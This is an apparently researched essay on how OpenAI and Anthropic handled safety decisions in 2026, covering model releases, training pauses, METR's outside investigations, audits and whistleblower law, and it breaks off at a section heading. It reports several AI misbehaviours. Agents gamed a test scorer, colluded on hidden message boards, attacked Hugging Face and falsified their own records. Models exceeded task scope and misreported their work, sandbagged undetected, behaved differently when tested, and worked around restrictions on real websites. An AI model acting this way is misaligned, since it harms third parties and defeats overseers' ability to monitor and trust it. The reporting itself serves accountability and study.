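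Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework's rule about halting development at the Critical level required the slowdown. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, though. In August it had only failed to rule out the Critical rating, and when it gave the rating on September 1, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. The rule still seems to have helped, because it set a consequence for the testers' result in advance. The two employees who wrote about monitoring, by contrast, had to persuade executives that their warning called for action.

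*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI is now revising the framework to cover training as well as release. The revision could make the rules stricter, but it will also let OpenAI change what the Critical level requires just after its first model reached that level.

It is unclear who made the decisions about Astra. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive decides, but OpenAI mentioned neither the group nor the board in its four announcements between August 7 and September 3. Outsiders cannot tell whether Sam Altman followed the group's advice or whether the board discussed the release. OpenAI could make this clear with one sentence in each announcement, without revealing anything dangerous.

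### What the delay cost and what it bought

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. OpenAI had not published a launch date, so the delay may have been shorter. Altman said the training pause would mostly affect later releases (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned other customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

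The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call should pause the work unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools, which supports the two employees' complaint.

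The extra work made Astra safer in OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for harmful cybersecurity help, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI staff also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack and left tempting targets within reach. Without its safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

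OpenAI released Astra knowing that it had become harder to monitor in one respect. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the previous model and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI did not simply ignore the finding, since it gave a reason that others can dispute, but that reason holds only if Astra behaves the same way outside the tests as in them.

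The British government's AI Security Institute soon reported less reassuring results. In its simulations, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code, and it carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. The institute's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI's test resembled the attack its engineers had just worked to prevent, while the institute's tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave.

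### Whether OpenAI cancelled or delayed GPT-6.1 Astra

On Friday, September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. Within hours, it paused training of its latest models, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The following Monday, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the company confirmed the decision.

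Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. Both accounts are consistent with Jackson's report that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the network that developers refine in the last stages of training. That means OpenAI cancelled the planned release of one version but kept its base model. By November customers were using GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

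OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope of its task, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. People are less likely to catch an agent that exceeds its instructions if it also misreports its actions.

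The concerns came from OpenAI's researchers, but the company did not name the person who made the final decision. No risk threshold obviously required the decision, because the framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, such as help with a biological attack, and not whether it is honest. The decision fits better with OpenAI's 2025 promise, made after its sycophantic GPT-4o update, to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. In August 2026, OpenAI had also begun to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. If the company published the score GPT-6.1 needed and the date it set that score, outsiders could check that the requirement predated the result.

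OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help. The news broke the day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the loss was smaller than it might have been because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month and two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before.

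### Other reasons OpenAI had to wait

A shortage of computing power could also have given OpenAI a reason to delay GPT-6.1. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in early September because Astra was straining its capacity. A model that persists longer at tasks would probably need even more computing power. But OpenAI could have dealt with a shortage by launching GPT-6.1 to fewer customers, as it did at first with GPT-6, and it did not need to say publicly that its model was deceptive.

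Sceptics quoted by 刘 after the August pause suspected that it was marketing or an excuse for training that had gone badly, and said that outsiders could not tell the two apart. Marketing is a poor explanation for GPT-6.1, because OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it, and Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about model safety. The suspicion of failed training is harder to dismiss for the August pause, because OpenAI released no failing score. It is a weaker objection for GPT-6.1, because training that makes a model less honest is also a failure that safety tests should detect.

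OpenAI's finances gave it reasons to release models quickly. Its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was higher, at more than $11.5 billion, and both companies were preparing to go public. A company in that position loses sales by delaying a release, though it would lose more from a second attack like the one on Hugging Face.

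Politics is a stronger rival explanation, at least for the September training pause. OpenAI announced the pause within hours of admitting the incidents on government websites, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the following Tuesday. The decision on GPT-6.1 came in the same few days, so the political pressure may have made executives more willing to accept a result they would otherwise have disputed.

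OpenAI also needed to keep its researchers. Several safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more would have left without the August pause. If he is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to heed its staff's warnings. Employees' threat to leave had brought Altman back in 2023, and the same kind of pressure may have strengthened the people asking him to slow down in 2026, though it works only while those people are hard to replace.

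Together, these motives explain the training pauses about as well as safety findings do. They explain the GPT-6.1 decision less well, because OpenAI cited specific test results that embarrassed it and accepted a commercial loss. Jackson credits OpenAI for that decision but objects that the company had to make it at all, since a less scrupulous rival could release a similar model and take its customers.

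### What Anthropic restricted and paused

Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers the two forms because it found that the model's skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. When Anthropic released a safer version of an earlier Mythos in June, its product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Her phrase suggests that Anthropic chose to be cautious and was not required to by a rule.

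Restricting access to a model costs a developer much less than withholding it. Anthropic can still charge the general public for Fable and approved organisations for Mythos, and the restriction reduces its legal exposure if a criminal tries to get help from a model. Commercial interest could therefore explain much of the restriction, without making it less useful. But restricting customers' access doesn't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company, which was the next problem Anthropic faced.

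In late July, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests in which staff had accidentally left them connected to the internet. On August 14, the company said that the safeguards described in a 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. In early September, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause was probably under way when the company made its August statement. The two are compatible if Anthropic meant that its safeguards made further pauses unnecessary, but an employee or customer who read only the August statement would have wrongly thought that the company had not paused training.

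On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably makes some tests less realistic, since agents that will work on the web need to be tested there. But it is easy to enforce, because engineers can check whether a test machine is connected much more easily than whether a model will follow an instruction.

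The suspension came late. In one case in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police later complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. OpenAI made its disclosure about government websites two weeks before Anthropic made its own, so OpenAI's bad publicity may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish what it had found.

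### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make release decisions, so they presumably approved the terms on which Mythos went on sale. The officer can insist on a proper assessment but shares the release decision with the chief executive.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026). On almost every other matter, a holding company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote. Public shareholders therefore cannot replace the board to force a release. The Trust cannot easily hold back a single model by choosing directors, because that is as blunt a tool as dismissing Altman was. Its vote on some Risk Reports gives it more direct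 power over a release.

### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In the revised policy, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe", because the developer that paused would lose its influence over the technology and careless developers would determine how fast it advanced.

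The argument against pausing alone is strongest for dangers that any developer's model could create. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, a pause at Anthropic protects nobody. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside the company, such as an agent breaking out of its tests, because Anthropic can prevent those by pausing training, whatever its rivals do. The July incidents were of this kind. A narrower commitment to pause when Anthropic cannot contain its own models would have withstood the argument.

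Critics saw the change as a retreat. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the dropped commitment and also objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center reported in its newsletter *AISN #86* (2026) that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The critics' case is stronger because a promise to pause only if others do may never take effect. If three developers each wait for the other two to pause, all three carry on, even if each would prefer that everyone stopped.

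Anthropic's pause that summer complicates the criticism, since the company stopped some training for weeks without a binding commitment to do so. But a pause of several weeks is easy to accept after a public embarrassment. A binding promise would be most valuable when a pause might last for months, the evidence is disputed and a rival is about to release something better. Freedman told Axios that the length of these efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behavior. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, was more hopeful about OpenAI's August pause. She argued that developers need "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that no fixed delay can guarantee it.

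### Staff who doubt the unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release the models they were testing internally. The report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions at the two companies, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Researchers disagreed with executives, and with one another, about how fast to go. Some were confident that people could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause training new models. Some researchers accused management of putting competition ahead of safety.

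Twenty interviews can show that employees disagree, but not how many hold each view, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said after the company's stock market debut that it would not speed up training or release until it was confident of safety and human control. He also promised not to yield to commercial or political pressure. According to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman had given a similar answer to an earlier critic, David Robinson, saying the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Both replies depend on the companies being able to tell when a model is safe, which the worried researchers dispute.

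Their main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had raised the same problem publicly in September. If he is right, GPT-6.1's bad results were more informative than GPT-6's good ones, because recognising a test could explain a good result but not a bad one. But an employee who distrusts a good result can only argue about what the test failed to measure.

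## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

An employee who doubts a reassuring test result could use support from an outside evaluator who can see the evidence and has no product to launch. In 2026, the outside evaluator at OpenAI and Anthropic was often METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In February it began a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR later examined OpenAI and Anthropic in more depth, on terms that varied considerably between reviews.

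### Six days at OpenAI

On July 29, about two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders study what its agents had done. Two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit by METR. It supplied about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's reasoning and actions, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This overrepresented agents that joined the attack, so the sample was poor for judging how common the behaviour was. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the unsanctioned message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. METR then traced 100 random messages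 back to their authors and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, found one another and pooled their work. Within hours they could produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get past this check, which OpenAI had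 never built, as far as METR could tell.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, though OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Some also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts.

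OpenAI had already disclosed some of this at Black Hat, a security conference, where it said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. METR mainly added a close analysis of the agents' motives by people outside OpenAI. METR did not check OpenAI's account of the attack, which was outside the agreed scope.

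### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

METR had recently set out what a full investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, this included which training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

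OpenAI and METR agreed on seven narrower questions. Six were close to questions on METR's list, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out the training, the countermeasures and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier message boards and the later compromise of its own systems.

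There was a practical case for these limits, since OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way. But the excluded questions were the most relevant to whether OpenAI could safely continue. Because the investigators could not assess safeguards, they had no way to determine whether the two employees who had emailed executives about monitoring were right.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over 100. OpenAI also cut some context on how the research model was trained. METR could tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and it wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

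METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. Its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis is more troubling than the money, because Sol was one of the two models in the attack. METR warned that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. A model from another developer could recheck a sample of the work. If that model's weights were public, OpenAI could run it on its own machines without sharing the transcripts outside the company.

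METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, a problem for any evaluator that needs an invitation. It acknowledged that this concern affected some judgment calls in drafting and negotiating the text, but it stood by its conclusions.

The investigation clearly changed what OpenAI shared, since OpenAI provided most of the transcripts in response to METR's objections. OpenAI also used METR's work in its own report. The evidence is weaker that METR prompted OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August, which followed Astra's test results and came almost three weeks before METR published. After METR reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October, OpenAI widened its coverage. METR probably influenced that change, but OpenAI had been expanding its monitoring since the attack and might have closed some of the gaps anyway.

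### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its case that its models are safe enough, which gives outsiders specific claims to criticise. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March 3 one.

In May, METR also found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made this criticism even in its updated version, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make.

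Judging by the sequence of drafts, METR's comments appear to have improved both documents. But an evaluator can spend months improving a company's explanation of a decision the company has already made, so a better document counts as action only if a release depends on it.

The October review concerned *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent less pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

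In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or Anthropic's training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

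The first reason matters most for future releases. If a model is safe because it is not very capable, that reason stops applying once Anthropic trains a more capable one. Anthropic would then have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found weak.

Anthropic commented on a draft of the review. It had the right to cut any part or block publication but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method but kept all its conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much more access. The published criticism cannot have caused this. Anthropic may have seen a draft by then, but it had already promised the access in September. The review helped the public judge Anthropic's argument, but there is little sign that it changed a release or a safeguard.

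In November, METR published a review of another part of the same Risk Report, after seeing much more of the underlying evidence. This part concerned AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models more capable faster than safety work can keep up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company is supposed to become more careful.

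This is the most useful kind of disagreement, because a risk threshold works only if someone recognises when a model has reached it. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous Risk Report. When a company sets and changes its own threshold and also judges whether a model has reached it, an outsider's opinion on that judgement is very valuable. But this opinion came late. Nearly four months separate July 15 from the review, and a developer can train and release a new model in that time.

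### An incident Anthropic found before METR did

The clearest effect of an outside review at Anthropic was the discovery of another cybersecurity incident before the reviewers had read anything. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents before it disclosed its models' break-ins in late July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

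Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. Anthropic did not report the less serious actions on real websites until October.

Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without METR. Preparing records for someone else forces a company to ask whether they are complete, which staff who were satisfied with their own search had less reason to do. A developer could get some of this benefit at little expense by having a second team assemble the evidence for every serious incident from scratch.

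### How independent METR is

| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack | Misalignment | AI that speeds up AI research |
| Evidence METR saw | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, nine researchers | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The internal Risk Report and extensive other private data |
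| Company's power over the text | Could redact non-public information | Could redact anything or block publication | Could redact non-public information |
| What the company removed | Some training details and most word-for-word excerpts | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The last column also covers METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared alongside the November review. Anthropic said it made its cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it was unable to discuss. But readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, even though an outside review is supposed to make that unnecessary.

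In these three cases, METR could publish less of its evidence about the company where it had seen the most. Anthropic had the strongest formal power over the October text, but it had little to remove because METR had worked from a single document. Giving evaluators more access therefore does not automatically give the public more evidence.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit.

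METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic despite these ties, though nobody can tell whether an evaluator without them would have been harsher. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can advise against a release but cannot delay one, and it reaches directors and regulators mainly by publishing. OpenAI's directors can read the public version of the August investigation, but they will see the fuller private report only if someone passes it to them. A contract could require the company to send every private report to the board's safety committee on the day the executives receive it.

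Ajeya Cotra, one of the August investigators, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. The personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Without these, an evaluator can offer only an expert opinion. If Cotra is right, evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other experts can disagree with them, and Anthropic's cuts in November do more damage than they would in an ordinary audit.

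### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, Altman publicly committed to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to the open letter from Korbak and colleagues. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the same phrase that month in a proposal covering every leading developer. Evaluators inside each company would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

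Such access would remove some of the limits METR faced in August. An evaluator already working inside the company can follow a problem from one system to another without first agreeing on seven questions. Reviews could also happen early enough to affect a release.

Anthropic acted on the promise within about a month, announcing on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to redact some sensitive material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the developer they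 assess. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI has done less. According to NPR, the company's November pilot programme fell well short of Altman's promise. By then, OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, METR's contact for the August investigation.

Both companies made their promises after serious incidents and under intense public attention. Anthropic says it also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a company can end a voluntary arrangement, and will be most tempted to do so when an evaluator is about to publish something damaging. A fixed term of two or three years, with a public explanation if the company ends it early, would make it harder to withdraw.

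### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

A compulsory audit avoids the problem METR described in August, because the developer must have another audit the next year, however harsh the last one was. It also covers large developers that would never have invited an evaluator. But a legal duty does not guarantee that an auditor will disclose what it knows. Lehman's auditor had legal duties, and its partners never told the bank's directors about the $50 billion.

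The main weakness of an annual audit is its timing. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra the month after it released GPT-6 Astra, so a yearly audit could come several models too late. Audits are better suited to procedural questions with definite answers, such as whether the company ran every test its safety framework requires and whether the person who approved a release had seen the results. Cotra's doubts apply much less to these questions. Judging whether a particular model is misaligned takes specialists who see it before release, so developers would still need evaluators like METR after 2028.

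### An audit team that reports to the board

A developer can check its own procedures without a law or an outsider. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a permanent team inside the company that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

Schuett's proposal follows a model common in banking, which divides responsibility for risk among three groups. At an AI developer, the first would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the safety staff who advise and challenge them. The third would be internal audit, which takes no part in that work and tells the directors whether the other two groups are doing it properly. Internal audit would check whether the company's tests were sound and whether the results reached the right people, but it would not usually retest a model for dangerous abilities.

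If OpenAI had had such a team at the time, the two employees who complained about monitoring could have taken their complaint to the auditors, since Schuett also wants internal audit to serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The auditors could have counted how many test runs the company was monitoring and given the figure to the board's safety committee, without asking the executives who set the schedule. The directors could then have discussed that figure rather than a dispute between employees and their superiors.

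Schuett notes that research on other industries links internal audit to stronger financial controls and better fraud prevention. Those links are open to the same doubt as the hotline results.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise a bad practice. Friction is the least serious drawback, since auditors can examine most procedures between releases. To limit capture, the board could appoint the head of the audit team, set their pay and require board approval to dismiss them. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding shares would be worth applying to auditors too, because people whose savings depend on the next launch have a reason to overlook problems.

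Skill may be the hardest requirement to meet. An auditor would need to understand dangerous-capability tests well enough to notice what they miss, and the safety teams are competing to hire the same people. A developer could start with two or three experienced staff from those teams, provided they do not audit their own earlier work.

An internal team would have one clear advantage over METR, because the board could see everything. Anthropic withheld evidence in November to keep it from competitors, and that reason does not apply to a report for its own directors. The public would still learn only what the company chose to publish.

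## What the law now protects at AI companies

An internal audit team cannot help employees who are afraid to talk to it or who have agreed not to talk to anyone else. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned.

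Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. OpenAI had apparently used such agreements since 2017. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said no one had spoken up earlier because everyone before Kokotajlo had signed and so could not talk.

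The news site Vox published the terms on May 17, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman said he had not known about the clause that allowed it, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI then dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released most former employees from it. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer. Both companies acted voluntarily, and no new law stopped other developers from offering the same contract.

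### Dangers that broke no law

On June 4, 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and, once a good anonymous process existed, should try it before going public.

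The letter's main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks its signatories feared were unregulated. California's general whistleblower law, for example, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation. Suppose a tester in 2024 had found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and her employer planned to release it anyway. No statute forbade the release, so her warning would have disclosed no violation. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not prohibit, and the law did not clearly prohibit dismissing her for the warning. The Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts would have helped her only if she could connect the danger to securities fraud or a similar breach.

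OpenAI's contracts may have broken the law even if its models did not. In July 2024, a letter to the SEC on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate them, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes. According to KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, the letter alleged four violations:

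- The ban on criticism made no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves broke securities law.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress offers whistleblowers.

In August, Senator Charles Grassley asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley, 2024). According to AIWI, neither the SEC nor OpenAI has disclosed whether the agency took any action. Even complete success at the SEC would not have protected the tester in the example, because it would have secured her right to report securities violations and she had none to report.

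### What SB 53 covers

California closed part of this gap with SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The new protection applies only to a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not qualify, and the definition does not mention contractors or former employees. Critics object in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened other safeguards. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that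 some advocates might not have had time to respond to changes printed late the week before.

One of the two things a covered employee may report is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The employee may report the danger even if the company has broken no law. The tester who found that a model could help make a pathogen would now be protected if she had reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious.

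The other is a violation of SB 53 itself. The law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to comply with their own published safety frameworks, so a company may have broken the law if a team skips a test that its framework requires. SB 53 also preserves the right of other employees to report such violations under California's general whistleblower law. That right covers an engineer who trains models and reports the skipped test, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

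Many serious concerns still fall outside both categories. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 might have harmed many vulnerable people one at a time, but not 50 in a single incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, her objection would probably not have counted as a warning of catastrophic risk under SB 53.

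### Channels and remedies

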